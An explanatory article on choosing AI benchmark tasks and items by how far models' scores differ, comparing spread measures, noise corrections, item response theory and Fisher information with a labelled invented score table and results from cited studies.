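# Choosing benchmark tasks by how far models differ on them

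## Benchmark suites, score matrices and the problem of too many datasets

An AI benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems and tracking their progress. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses a much-cited definition by Raji and colleagues, in which a benchmark combines one or more datasets with a metric and represents some task or ability. The dataset holds the questions, and the metric turns a system's answers into a number, most often the percentage it got right. Many benchmarks are bundles of older datasets. GLUE, a well-known test of language understanding from 2018, combines nine. Anyone building such a bundle can include every available dataset and average the scores, or keep only datasets on which models differ and which do not repeat one another.

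Here, a task is a dataset or test with its own score, and is the unit a designer keeps or drops. An item is one question or problem inside a task, and a suite is a set of tasks reported together. People who test agents (AI systems that work through many steps with tools such as a browser or a terminal) usually call each problem a task. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports a run of 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, which would be 6,627 items from 54 tasks in the terms used here.

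A score matrix is a table of results with a row for each model and a column for each task. The columns can also be individual test items, in which case the entries are often just right or wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter, calls this finer table a response matrix and lists some real ones: 48 models by 12,257 items for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 134 systems by 500 items for SWE-bench Verified, in which systems fix bugs in real software. For agents, each row is a model together with its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and keeps it running, because both affect the score.

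Real score matrices are mostly empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered every public score they could find for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and filled 7.6% of the cells. After they removed models and benchmarks with few scores, 84 models and 133 benchmarks remained, with only 23.3% of the cells filled. Most of the available scores are for popular models on popular benchmarks, so the missing scores are not random. The available scores are also somewhat imprecise. A second run with identical prompts can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and different testing software can change it by more than 5.

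### Why there are so many

*Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared database of evaluation results, covers 2,273 distinct benchmarks. Shi and colleagues count more than 200 new benchmarks since 2024 for agents alone. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) indexes 51 for "physical AI", meaning models that reason about space and control robots. Developers also report many benchmarks per model release. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found 40 rows of language benchmarks for Qwen3.5 and 43 for Kimi K2.5.

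People have decent reasons for making new benchmarks, such as when models reach the top scores on the old ones, questions leak into training data, or someone finds a shortcut that gives the right answer without the skill. But Navasardyan and Davtyan point out that each new benchmark is assumed to measure something the existing ones miss, and hardly anyone checks whether it does. Their example is pointing, where a model has to mark a location in an image. Google's report on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gives scores for that one skill on four separate benchmarks.

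Running everything is also expensive. Shi and colleagues ran eight models, each under two scaffolds, three times on their 54 tasks. The runs used 226 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and cost more than $300,000 in computing.

A designer facing this surplus has two options. Simple aggregation means running every available task and averaging the scores, usually with equal weights. Selection means comparing how a set of reference models scored on the candidate tasks, and keeping the tasks that separate those models without duplicating one another. Xiao, Fu and colleagues (2022) raised the question early, for text classification, in *Are All the Datasets in Benchmark Necessary?* All four of their systems scored within about half a point of each other on DBpedia, one of the most cited datasets in that field.

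### Five models and six tasks

An invented score matrix shows how the two options can disagree. The scores are percentages.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 97 | 80 | 78 | 52 | 3 | 62 | 62.0 |
| M2 | 96 | 70 | 69 | 75 | 2 | 58 | 61.7 |
| M3 | 96 | 60 | 61 | 40 | 2 | 57 | 52.7 |
| M4 | 95 | 50 | 48 | 55 | 1 | 50 | 49.8 |
| M5 | 95 | 40 | 41 | 45 | 2 | 48 | 45.2 |

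M1 beats M2 on five of the six tasks, by a total of 25 points: 10 on B, 9 on C, 4 on F and 1 each on A and E. M2 wins only on D, by 23 points. M1's net advantage is therefore 2 points over six tasks, so its average is only slightly higher, at 62.0 to M2's 61.7.

C puts the models in exactly the same order as B, and its scores never differ from B's by more than 2 points. If a designer drops C as a near copy, M1's advantage shrinks to 16 points against M2's 23, and M2 leads by 60.2 to 58.8. Dropping B instead also puts M2 ahead, by 60.0 to 58.4. M1 loses its lead because it is good at whatever B and C measure, which the average counted twice when both tasks were in the suite. A designer can't tell from the scores whether that ability deserves double weight.

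The same thing happens with real models. Navasardyan and Davtyan ranked 51 models by their plain average on 12 tasks, then merged each of two pairs of near-duplicate tasks into a single column and ranked the models again. Twenty-two models moved by three or more places, with GPT-4o rising nine and MiMo-Embodied-7B falling nine. Navasardyan and Davtyan don't present the second ranking as the correct one, because merging columns is also a choice.

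### Spread, noise and overlap

The standard deviation, the simplest of several measures of spread, describes how far a set of scores typically lies from its mean. It is the square root of the sum of the squared distances from the mean divided by the number of scores minus one. Task B's five scores have a mean of 60 and squared distances that sum to 1,000, so their standard deviation is the square root of 1,000/4, or 15.8 points. The same calculation gives 0.8 points for task A.

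Spread on its own can mislead, since a test with a limited number of items also produces differences by luck. The standard error estimates how much. For a model that answers a share s of n items correctly, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

√( s(1 − s) / n )

If each task in the table has 500 items, M1's 80% on B has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 76.5% to 83.5%. The standard error of the difference between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For M1 and M2 on B, this is 2.7 points, and the 10-point gap is more than three times as large. On A, it is 1.2 points, so the 1-point gap could easily be chance.

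Two models that answer the same items tend to get the same ones wrong, so Miller recommends comparing them item by item, which cancels part of the chance variation. If their item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the chance variation on B falls from 2.7 points to 1.9.

The formula can also underestimate the standard error because it assumes independent items, and reading tests often ask many questions about one passage. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that standard errors of this kind work for tests with thousands of items but fail for small ones. They advise against using them below a few hundred items, and many agent benchmarks are that small.

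Correlation measures how closely two columns move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (exactly in step). The correlation is 0.996 between B and C and 0.40 between B and D. Rank correlation compares the models' ranks and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. It is exactly 1 between B and F, although the models span 40 points on B and 14 on F. Navasardyan and Davtyan use rank correlation as their default for comparing pairs of tasks because their tasks' mean scores vary so widely, from 30 to 82.

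The share of variance explained, R², measures how well one column can be predicted from others. The best straight line for predicting C from B leaves squared errors that sum to 6.7, while the squared distances of C's scores from their mean sum to 909, so R² is 1 − 6.7/909, or 0.993. Predicting D from B gives 0.16. A high R² is the usual sign that tasks are redundant, but a task with predictable scores can still be useful. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who predict scores in that paper, note that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails or whether it has seen the questions before.

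All of these figures are reliable only when they are computed from a decent number of models. With five models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.40 between B and D runs from roughly −0.75 to 0.95, so almost any correlation remains plausible.

### The item response curve

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing. It puts models and items on one scale and assumes that a model's chance of getting an item right depends on the distance between them. In the common two-parameter version, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* sets out, the chance is

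P(correct) = σ( a(θ − b) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Each model has a single ability score, θ. Each item has a difficulty b, which is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success, and a discrimination a, which sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point.

On an item with difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 1, two models with abilities 0 and 2 succeed 27% and 73% of the time. If a = 3, they succeed 5% and 95% of the time, so a single answer is much stronger evidence of which model gave it. If a is near zero, both models succeed about half the time.

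Software estimates all three quantities together from the response matrix. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) explains that a right answer to a hard and highly discriminating item then raises a model's estimated ability more than a right answer to an easy one. Some researchers simplify by giving every item the same discrimination value, a. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested and rejected this simplification on all eight benchmarks it examined, because discrimination varied about tenfold within each. For multiple-choice items, researchers can set a minimum probability of a right answer to account for guessing, around 25% with four options.

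The curve also works for whole tasks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so they set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0. This put the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

Ho and colleagues assume that each model has a single ability, which they say is false but chose for simplicity. The invented table violates this assumption because M1 is well ahead of M2 on B and well behind on D, and no pair of θ values can produce both gaps as long as a is positive.

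### What the selection is for

Designers select tasks for at least three different purposes, and a good choice for one can be a poor choice for another.

The most familiar purpose is to rank today's models. A task is useful for this if it separates them by more than noise would. Task B does this well. Tasks A and E hardly do, since no two models differ by more than 2 points on either, so a designer who only wants a ranking loses little by dropping both.

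Others want tasks that leave room for future models to improve. Ho and colleagues observe that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning the best models all score near the maximum. Shi and colleagues therefore filtered their 6,627 items for difficulty and quality, keeping 82, and none of the systems they then tried passed more than 30%. A no longer serves this purpose, because M1 has only 3 points left to gain on it. E, which was useless for ranking, may be the most valuable task in the table, provided that its items can be solved at all.

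The third purpose is to estimate how well a model does in a domain, say medicine or office work. In its *New Report*, from February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on the fixed questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, the score to expect across the wider set of similar questions. Evaluators often conflate the two. Generalized accuracy is less certain, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, add that a score is an average over items of particular difficulties. If the test is mostly easy and the real work mostly hard, two models can look tied on the test when they are far apart on the real work. They propose stating a target distribution, the mix of difficulties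 the evaluator cares about, and measuring how far the test departs from it.

Whether models differ on a task doesn't matter when the goal is to estimate their performance in a domain. If the domain contains plenty of work like A, then A belongs in the suite, even if scores on it barely vary. Suppose the six tasks represent some domain fairly, and a designer keeps only the three with the widest spread, B, C and D. M1's average rises from 62.0 to 70.0 and M5's falls from 45.2 to 42.0. M1 still ranks above M5, but the new averages are wrong as estimates of how often each model succeeds in the domain, and the gap between the models has grown from 17 points to 28.

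Educational testers have argued over much the same distinction since the 1960s. A score is norm-referenced when it places someone relative to other test-takers and criterion-referenced when it compares them with a fixed standard. A question that every pupil answers correctly can be good evidence that they have learned the material, even though it doesn't help rank them. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) classes the usual AI benchmark as norm-referenced and objects that AI has no stable population of test-takers to serve as the norm. It urges a move to fixed standards but acknowledges that these require a much better understanding of the property being measured. James Popham, an early writer on the idea, argues in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* that the distinction applies to the inferences people draw from scores and that there is no such thing as a "norm-referenced test".

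## Measuring the performance gap between models

To keep the tasks that separate models, a benchmark designer needs a measure of how far apart the models' scores are. Researchers use several, and these can give very different results. By one measure, task E in the invented table separates the models best, even though no model scores above 3% on it.

### Range, standard deviation and hit rate

The range is the highest score minus the lowest, which is 40 points on task B and 2 on task A. Since it depends on only two models, one very weak model can make it large even if all the others are tied. The standard deviation uses every score, and is 15.8 on B, 15.1 on C, 13.4 on D, 5.8 on F, 0.84 on A and 0.71 on E.

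Xiao and colleagues start from the standard deviation and add a version for tasks near their ceiling. It multiplies the standard deviation by the room that the average model has left:

scaled spread = standard deviation × (highest possible score − mean score)

Three systems that score 88, 92 and 93 have a mean of 91 and a standard deviation of 2.646. The mean is 9 points below the maximum of 100, and multiplying the standard deviation by 9 gives a scaled spread of 23.81. If all three systems scored 5 points more, the standard deviation would stay the same, but the scaled spread would fall to 10.58 because the mean would be only 4 points below the maximum.

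The extra factor measures headroom, not how far apart the models are. E has a slightly smaller standard deviation than A, but its scaled spread is about 20 times as large because the average model has 98 points left to gain on E and only 4 on A. The factor is useful to a designer who wants to leave room for future models, but it doesn't help rank current ones.

Their third measure, the hit rate, tests whether the order of the models would stay the same with a different sample of test items. For each pair of models, a program draws many random samples of the items and counts how often the model with the better full score is also ahead in the sample. The hit rate is the average over all pairs. It is 1 if the order never changes and about 0.5 if the order is random. If A and B have 500 items each, M1 would stay ahead of M2 in nearly every sample on B and in about 80% of samples on A. Computing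 the hit rate requires every model's answer to every item, while computing the standard deviation requires only the scores on a leaderboard.

To see whether the simpler measures are good enough, Xiao and colleagues trained BERT (a network pretrained on a large body of text) and three older designs on nine text classification datasets. The hit rate had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the standard deviation and 0.73 with the scaled spread. Nine datasets are too few to say which of the two is better, since the 95% interval around 0.83 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.96. DBpedia has more than 3,000 citations, but the four systems nearly tied on it, and it came last on all three measures, with a standard deviation of 0.22 and a hit rate of 0.68.

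Xiao and colleagues also recommend some neglected datasets, such as ADE, which covers adverse drug reactions and had fewer than 200 citations. Their own numbers support this recommendation less well, because ADE's hit rate is 0.78, below the 0.81 of Yelp reviews, a popular dataset that they class among the worst. Most of ADE's spread comes from one system that scores 3 points below the other three, which are within a point of each other.

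Xiao and colleagues then applied the two measures that take little compute to the top five systems on public leaderboards. In GLUE, the tasks that separated these systems least were SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews) and STS-B (the similarity of sentences). In XTREME, a multilingual suite, they were BUCC and PAWS-X, both of which were left out of the suite's next version. Few researchers seemed to worry about weak separation. Of ten recent papers using such datasets, picked at random, only two had tested whether their differences were statistically significant.

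### Dividing by the mean

The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, is the average difference between two models' scores divided by twice the mean score. For n models it is

Gini = Σ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / (2 × n² × mean)

where the sum runs over every pair in both orders. On B, the gaps between the ten pairs add up to 200, or 400 in both orders, so the Gini coefficient is 400 / (2 × 25 × 60), or 0.133.

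Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, also divide by the mean. Their Discriminability Score is

DS = (standard deviation / mean) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart)

The published values match a standard deviation that divides by the number of models, instead of by one less as in the usual formula. On B, this standard deviation is 14.1 and all ten pairs of models are more than 2 points apart, so the score is 14.1/60, or 0.24.

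| Task | Range | Standard deviation | Scaled spread | Gini | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.84 | 3.5 | 0.004 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 15.8 | 632 | 0.133 | 0.24 |
| C | 37 | 15.1 | 612 | 0.128 | 0.23 |
| D | 35 | 13.4 | 626 | 0.120 | 0.22 |
| E | 2 | 0.71 | 69 | 0.160 | 0 |
| F | 14 | 5.8 | 262 | 0.052 | 0.08 |

The Gini coefficient ranks task E first because a 1-point gap between models is half the mean score on E but about a hundredth of the mean score on task A. The Discriminability Score avoids this ranking only because its second factor is zero for both tasks.

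The Gini coefficient can rank real tasks differently depending on whether it is calculated from accuracy or error rates. Navasardyan and Davtyan, who use it to choose among robotics benchmarks, report scores for two tests of pointing. Where2Place has a larger standard deviation than RefSpatial-Bench (19.8 points against 18.1) but a smaller Gini coefficient (0.265 against 0.343). RefSpatial-Bench gets the higher Gini coefficient because its mean score is lower (29.9 against 42.3). If they had used error rates, the standard deviations would be the same, but the Gini coefficient would be higher for Where2Place (0.194) than for RefSpatial-Bench (0.146). This reversal makes the Gini coefficient hard to defend as a measure of how far models differ.

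Qian and colleagues ran 11 models on 15 benchmarks. AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, got a Discriminability Score of 0.74, and MATH-500, an easier mathematics test, got 0.16. The researchers regard anything below 0.2 as minimal discrimination and suspect a ceiling effect on MATH-500. But the models' scores on MATH-500 range from 49% to 87%, and the standard deviations on the two benchmarks are similar, at 15.5 points on AIME and 12.5 on MATH-500. Most of the gap between 0.74 and 0.16 comes from dividing by the mean score, which is 19% on AIME and 71% on MATH-500.

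The 2-point threshold also works poorly for small tests. AIME 2024 has 30 items, each worth 3.3 points, so any two models that don't tie count as different.

### The slope of the response curve

All of these measures give the same value whether the stronger or the weaker model scores higher. The discrimination parameter a from item response theory reflects only differences that follow ability. For a whole task, the score s replaces the probability of a correct answer, and a is the rate at which the log-odds of the score, ln(s / (1 − s)), rise with ability.

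A rough version takes each model's average as its ability and fits a straight line to the log-odds of the scores on each task. For every 10-point rise in average, the log-odds rise by 0.91 on B, 0.85 on C, 0.47 on D, 0.29 on E and F, and 0.25 on A. D has nearly as large a standard deviation as B but only about half the slope, because M4 beats M1 on it. E and F have the same slope, although F's scores span 14 points and E's only 2, because log-odds stretch differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 1% to 3%, for example, is a large change in log-odds.

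Models can score similarly on a task even when its discrimination parameter, a, is high. In the two-parameter item response model, the curve of expected score against ability has a slope of a × P × (1 − P), where P is the expected score at a given ability. The slope peaks at a/4 when P is 50% and shrinks towards zero as P approaches 0% or 100%.

Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, based a measure on this steepness. They collected answers to the items of 29 language understanding datasets from 18 models, each at five stages of training. They deliberately included weak and half-trained models because strong models alone can give a poor fit. For each item they calculated the steepness at the ability of the best model, and they compared datasets by the 75th percentile of these values. Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO separated strong models best,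 while SNLI, MNLI and CommitmentBank looked saturated. The results barely changed when they refitted the curves without the four strongest models.

Such a verdict soon goes out of date, though. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 benchmarks by difficulty using newer models, and HellaSwag came tenth.

*MTEB-BR* (Stekel, 2026) tests text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) in Brazilian Portuguese and reports slopes for whole tasks, with the curve fitted to 93 models on 22 tasks. The slopes ran from 0.47 for a fact-checking task to 2.05 for a medical search task, and the six search tasks had the six steepest slopes. The slopes had a rank correlation of 0.88 with plain spread, and Stekel describes them as a compact restatement of which tasks spread models widely. The tasks that rank differently on the two measures are mostly those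 with scores near the top or bottom of the scale. For example, a test for toxic text, with a mean score of 0.82, has a smaller standard deviation than a test of sorting Wikipedia articles by topic (0.075 against 0.096) but a steeper slope (1.21 against 0.81).

Stekel also used the slopes to screen candidate tasks before settling on the 22. The screening hardly changed the models' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between their average scores before and after the final cut. Another candidate could be ruled out without statistics because every model scored a perfect 1.000 on it.

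### Subtracting the noise

The standard deviation includes differences that are due to luck, and their expected size is easy to estimate. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is on average the sum of the real variance between models and the sampling variance of their scores. So

real variance ≈ observed variance − average of s(1 − s)/n

Suppose each task in the invented table has 200 items. On F, the five values of s(1 − s) average 0.245, which gives a sampling variance of 0.245/200, or 12.2 in squared percentage points. Subtracting this from the observed variance of 34 leaves 21.8, so the corrected standard deviation is 4.7 points instead of 5.8. The same correction hardly changes the standard deviation on B, which falls from 15.8 to 15.5. On A, sampling error alone would produce a variance of about 2.0, more than the observed 0.7, so the scores contain no evidence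 of a real gap.

This correction subtracts too much if the models tend to miss the same items. If their item scores have a correlation of 0.5, only half the sampling variance should be subtracted, which makes F's corrected figure 5.3. A still shows no gap. With as few as five models, the correction is also rough.

Luck matters less when the models are very unequal. Quati, one of the smallest tasks in MTEB-BR, has 50 queries. Stekel puts the standard error of a Quati score at 0.035, while the standard deviation across the 93 models is 0.175, so luck accounts for about 4% of the variance. Even on the 30 items of AIME 2024, subtracting the sampling variance only reduces the standard deviation across models from 15.5 points to about 14. But a score of 20% on AIME has a standard error of 7 points, so the test can distinguish a very small model from a large one but not two similar models. Luck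 also has a larger effect when tasks are selected by their gaps, because the tasks with the widest observed gaps tend to be those where luck widened them.

### The best five, or strong against weak

The performance gap on a task depends on which models are compared. In the invented table, task B best separates the strongest model from the weakest, with M1 beating M5 by 40 points. Task D ranks fourth, with a gap of 7 points. When only the top two models are compared, D ranks first with a gap of 23 points, while the gap on B is 10.

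Items that separate strong models from weak ones may not separate strong models from each other. In an extreme case, Zhou and colleagues took the answers of 12 language models to 41,871 items and picked the 400 items with the highest discrimination. In a group of strong and weak models, the standard deviation of the scores was 43 points on these items, against 21 points on the full pool. When they removed the weak models, the variance on the same 400 items was zero to four decimal places.

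Items chosen by Fisher information separated the strong models better. Fisher information measures how much an answer reveals about a model's ability at a given ability level. In the two-parameter model it equals a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability of a correct answer. Even an item with high discrimination has little Fisher information if the models nearly always answer it correctly. On the 400 items with the most Fisher information, the strong models' standard deviation was 5.7 points, against 3.2 on the full pool. Their order also agreed better with rankings based on human preferences. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, rose from 0.24 to 0.71, though for only a handful of models.

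MTEB-BR shows the same contrast. Its 22 tasks cleanly separate 78.7% of all model pairs, but the top six models lie within 0.020 of each other and are effectively tied. Stekel estimates that ranking adjacent models at the top would take hundreds of tasks of the present difficulty.

A benchmark's spread is hard to interpret without a list of the models tested. Xiao and colleagues used the top five systems on each leaderboard, which suits a designer who wants to find the best system. The 11 models in *Benchmark²* range from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, so a high score for spread there mostly shows that a benchmark separates small models from large ones.

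### A simple model against a strong one

Researchers who work on tabular data, where a model predicts one column of a table from the others, now use the performance gap between models to decide which datasets enter a benchmark. Early suites had no such rule. In *OpenML Benchmarking Suites and the OpenML100*, Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2017) chose 100 datasets by properties such as size, known origin and class balance, without looking at scores. The later OpenML-CC18 suite has a minimal rule, listed among its criteria in *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), that excludes any dataset on which a model using only one column performs perfectly. A dataset on which such a model gets 99% can still enter, even if no other model does better.

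Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compare a simple model with two strong ones rather than with a perfect score. Many outcomes are partly unpredictable, so the best possible score on a dataset may be 85%, and a simple model that gets 84% leaves almost no room for improvement. They remove a dataset if logistic regression, a standard linear method, comes within 5% of both a neural network and a method based on decision trees, all with default settings. The 5% is relative to each strong model's score. If logistic regression gets 80%, the network 83% and the trees 84%, the differences are 3.6% and 4.8%, so they remove the dataset. If the trees get 86%, they keep it, because one strong model with a clear lead is enough.

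Grinsztajn and colleagues rescale the scores on each classification dataset before averaging them, so that the best model gets 1 and a model near the bottom gets 0. A dataset with a 1-point spread then counts as much as one with a 20-point spread. This makes the filter more important, because without it, rescaling could turn trivial differences on easy datasets into large ones.

Their 45 datasets can't be used to estimate how often a linear model is good enough, because they removed the datasets on which it was. Someone choosing a method for a new table might want to know this. The rule is also a poor guide to how much strong models differ, since a neural network and a tree method can both beat logistic regression by 10 points and be tied with each other.

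### Items that strong models fail and weak ones pass

The gap between two models on a task is a net result, since the weaker model does better on some items. Qian and colleagues count these inversions. They compare models of two or three sizes within each of four families, which gives ten comparisons per item, and assume that the larger model in each comparison is the stronger. If a share r of all comparisons are inversions, the benchmark's score is e^(−12r), which is 1 with no inversions, 0.55 with 5% and 0.30 with 10%. ARC, a set of science questions, scores 0.87, so about 1% of its comparisons are inversions. SIQA, a test of social reasoning, scores 0.23, so about 12% are inversions, which Qian and colleagues blame on flaws in its design.

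Flawed items may explain SIQA's inversions, but difficulty also affects how many a benchmark produces. An inversion occurs when the smaller model passes an item that the larger one fails, so it is impossible if the smaller model fails everything or the larger one passes everything. On AIME 2024, the smaller Llama model scored zero, so the Llama family was certain to get a perfect 1.00. On ARC, the largest model in each family gets about 94% right, so few inversions are possible. SIQA's scores lie between 25% and 54%, which leaves room for many more. If two models each got half the items right, independently of each other, they would produce inversions on a quarter of the items even if every item were sound.

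Inversions are better used to find items for a person to check. In four tasks, Stekel looked for items on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones, and flagged between 11% and 30% of the items that models disagreed on. The worst cases in a hate speech task were mainly borderline comments that people could reasonably judge differently. Stekel describes the list as a way to screen labels for review, not as a final judgment on them.

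Qian and colleagues calculate a benchmark's quality score from the inversion score (with a weight of 0.4), the Discriminability Score (0.3), and how well the benchmark's ranking of models agrees with those of other benchmarks in its field (0.3). The third measure gives benchmarks higher scores for duplicating each other. For example, two mathematics benchmarks, OmniMath and OlympiadBench, rank the 11 models in almost the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.99, which raises the quality scores of both.

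They also used the first two measures to select about 35% of the items. The ranking on these items agreed with the full ranking at a tau of 0.93, but random selection reached 0.91 ± 0.04. Selection widened the gaps between models, raising the Discriminability Score from 0.34 to 0.47. Choosing items of medium difficulty had the same effect, but the ranking was less stable when they resampled the items. Three models not used in the selection moved by an average of one place in the ranking.

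### Disagreement between models

*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible et al., 2025) chooses items by how much models disagree about them, without using the correct answers. It needs each model's probability for each possible answer. One of its two measures of disagreement, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the uncertainty of the models' average prediction minus the models' average individual uncertainty. If one model is certain of answer A and another is certain of B, their average prediction is split evenly and has 1 bit of uncertainty. Neither model is uncertain, so the divergence is 1 bit. If both models are split evenly between A and B, the divergence is 0 because their predictions are the same.

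The other measure takes the highest probability any model gives to each answer and adds these up. Ignoring a constant factor, the total is 1 when all models agree and 2 when they are certain of two different answers, so it is a soft count of the different answers given.

Models can disagree on an item without differing in performance. For example, two models that confidently choose different wrong answers disagree completely, but both score zero. Rubinstein and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the item with the greatest divergence is the most informative single item about a model's overall score. The proof applies to one item at a time, so two items that split the models in the same way can both rank near the top.

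One way to shorten a benchmark is to keep only the items on which models disagree most. A test of this method used 424 language models, the older ones to select the items and about 40 newer ones to check the result. The 100 items with the most disagreement were selected from the 14,000 in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and a program was trained to predict a model's full score from its outputs on those 100. The predictions were off by 1.07 points on average, and their rank correlation with the true scores was 0.987. With 100 random items and the same kind of program, the average error was 1.81 points and the rank correlation was 0.933. The prediction step is essential because a model's accuracy on the most disputed items is a poor estimate of its accuracy on the whole test.

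The result depends on having many earlier models. The rank correlation was 0.987 with 382 of them, 0.844 with 30 and 0.787 with 10. The method also requires a fixed list of possible answers, so it doesn't work for translation, summaries or other open-ended tasks.

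## Difficulty, and why the hardest tasks separate models least

An item that every model fails has no spread, just like an item that every model passes. The items that separate models best lie between these extremes, and finding them requires a measure of difficulty. Designers who want a benchmark to last usually look for hard items, so they risk choosing ones that every model fails.

### Pass rates and the parameter b

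The simplest measure of difficulty is the pass rate, the share of attempts by the reference models that succeed, but it depends on which models tried the item. Item response theory uses a difficulty parameter, b, which is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. This parameter should depend only on the item.

Suppose strong models have an ability of 2 and weak models an ability of −1. Item X has b = 1, item Y has b = 0, and both have a discrimination of 1. If only the strong models try X, they pass it 73% of the time. If only the weak models try Y, they pass it 27% of the time. Y looks much harder than X from these pass rates, although its b is lower. If equal numbers of strong and weak models tried both items, the pass rates would be 43% for X and 57% for Y, so X would be the harder item, as its b indicates.

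Public score matrices are prone to this problem because developers tend to test new models on new benchmarks. Fitting the item response curve can correct for it, but only if enough models and items overlap. If one group of models tried only item X and another tried only item Y, the results would look the same whether X was hard and its models strong, or X was easy and its models weak. When every model tries every item and all items have the same discrimination, pass rates and the difficulty parameter b give the same ranking of items by difficulty.

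In *STEM*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measure difficulty with eight Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. An item's difficulty is the rank, by size, of the smallest model that answers it correctly, provided that all the larger ones do too. They discard items that a smaller model answers correctly but a larger one gets wrong, and suspect that the models had memorised some of these. Luck can also produce this pattern, and a larger model isn't always better. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 32-billion-parameter model scores 49.5% and the 235-billion one 47.5%.

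### How much one answer reveals

The Fisher information formula shows why middling items are useful. With P as a model's chance of passing an item, the slope of the response curve is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a single result, which is the noise, is P(1 − P). Information is the squared slope divided by the noise:

information = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

Results on very hard items are less noisy, since nearly all of them are failures, but the curve is so flat there that these items still provide less information. Information peaks at P = 0.5, where it equals a²/4. It is half as large when P(1 − P) = 1/8, which gives P = (1 ± √½)/2, or about 0.15 and 0.85. An item with P = 0.3 or 0.7 still provides 84% of the maximum, but an item with P = 0.05 provides 19%, and one with P = 0.01 provides 4%.

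Information adds up across items, and the standard error of a model's estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. With 100 items that have a = 1 and P = 0.5, the total is 25 and the standard error is 0.2. If P is 0.02 instead, the standard error is 0.71, and reaching 0.2 would take about 1,280 such items.

The effect is easier to see in rankings. Suppose a strong model passes 6% of very hard items and a weak one passes 2%. On 20 such items, the strong model scores higher only 57% of the time. The two models tie 31% of the time, usually because both score zero, and the weak model scores higher 12% of the time. If the items were easier, the same difference in ability would give pass rates of 64% and 36%, and the strong model would score higher on 20 items about 95% of the time.

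An item's information depends on a² as well as on difficulty. An item with a = 2 and P = 0.1 provides more information than one with a = 1 and P = 0.5 (0.36 against 0.25). An item that every model passes half the time by chance has a = 0 and provides none, but a designer who selects by pass rate alone can't tell it from an informative one with the same pass rate. The pass rate is also an average over models, while P is a single model's probability of passing. If the top half of the models always pass an item and the bottom half always fail, its pass rate is 50%, but it can't rank the models within either half.

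### Keeping items with pass rates of 30% to 70%

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, turned the formula into a rule of testing new agents (models with their scaffolds) only on items that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. Ndzomga treated *a* as constant and chose the band in advance, aiming to drop about half the items. The data come from eight agent benchmarks that publish every agent's result on every item.

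To test the rule fairly, Ndzomga used nested cross-validation. This means setting some agents aside, computing pass rates and choosing items from the other agents' results only, and then checking the choice on the agents set aside. Ndzomga split the agents in five ways to vary how much the two groups differed. The first two hold out one agent at a time, either among agents that share a scaffold or among all agents. The third holds out a random fifth of the agents, and the fourth holds out every agent with a particular scaffold. The fifth chooses items for each new agent using only the results of agents submitted earlier.

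The mid-range rule had the highest average rank correlation with the full benchmarks, at 0.910. The easiest items came second with 0.894, and an even sample across difficulty levels got 0.875. Greedy selection, which keeps adding whichever item most improves the prediction of full scores, got 0.842. Random items got 0.816, and the hardest items got 0.638. Each method could use only as many items as the mid-range rule had kept.

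| Benchmark | Agents | Items | Items in band | Mid-range | Easiest | Greedy | Random (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 101 | 89 | 39 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.980 |
| GAIA | 32 | 165 | 82 | 0.946 | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.938 |
| SWE-bench Verified (part) | 28 | 50 | 21 | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.881 | 0.903 |
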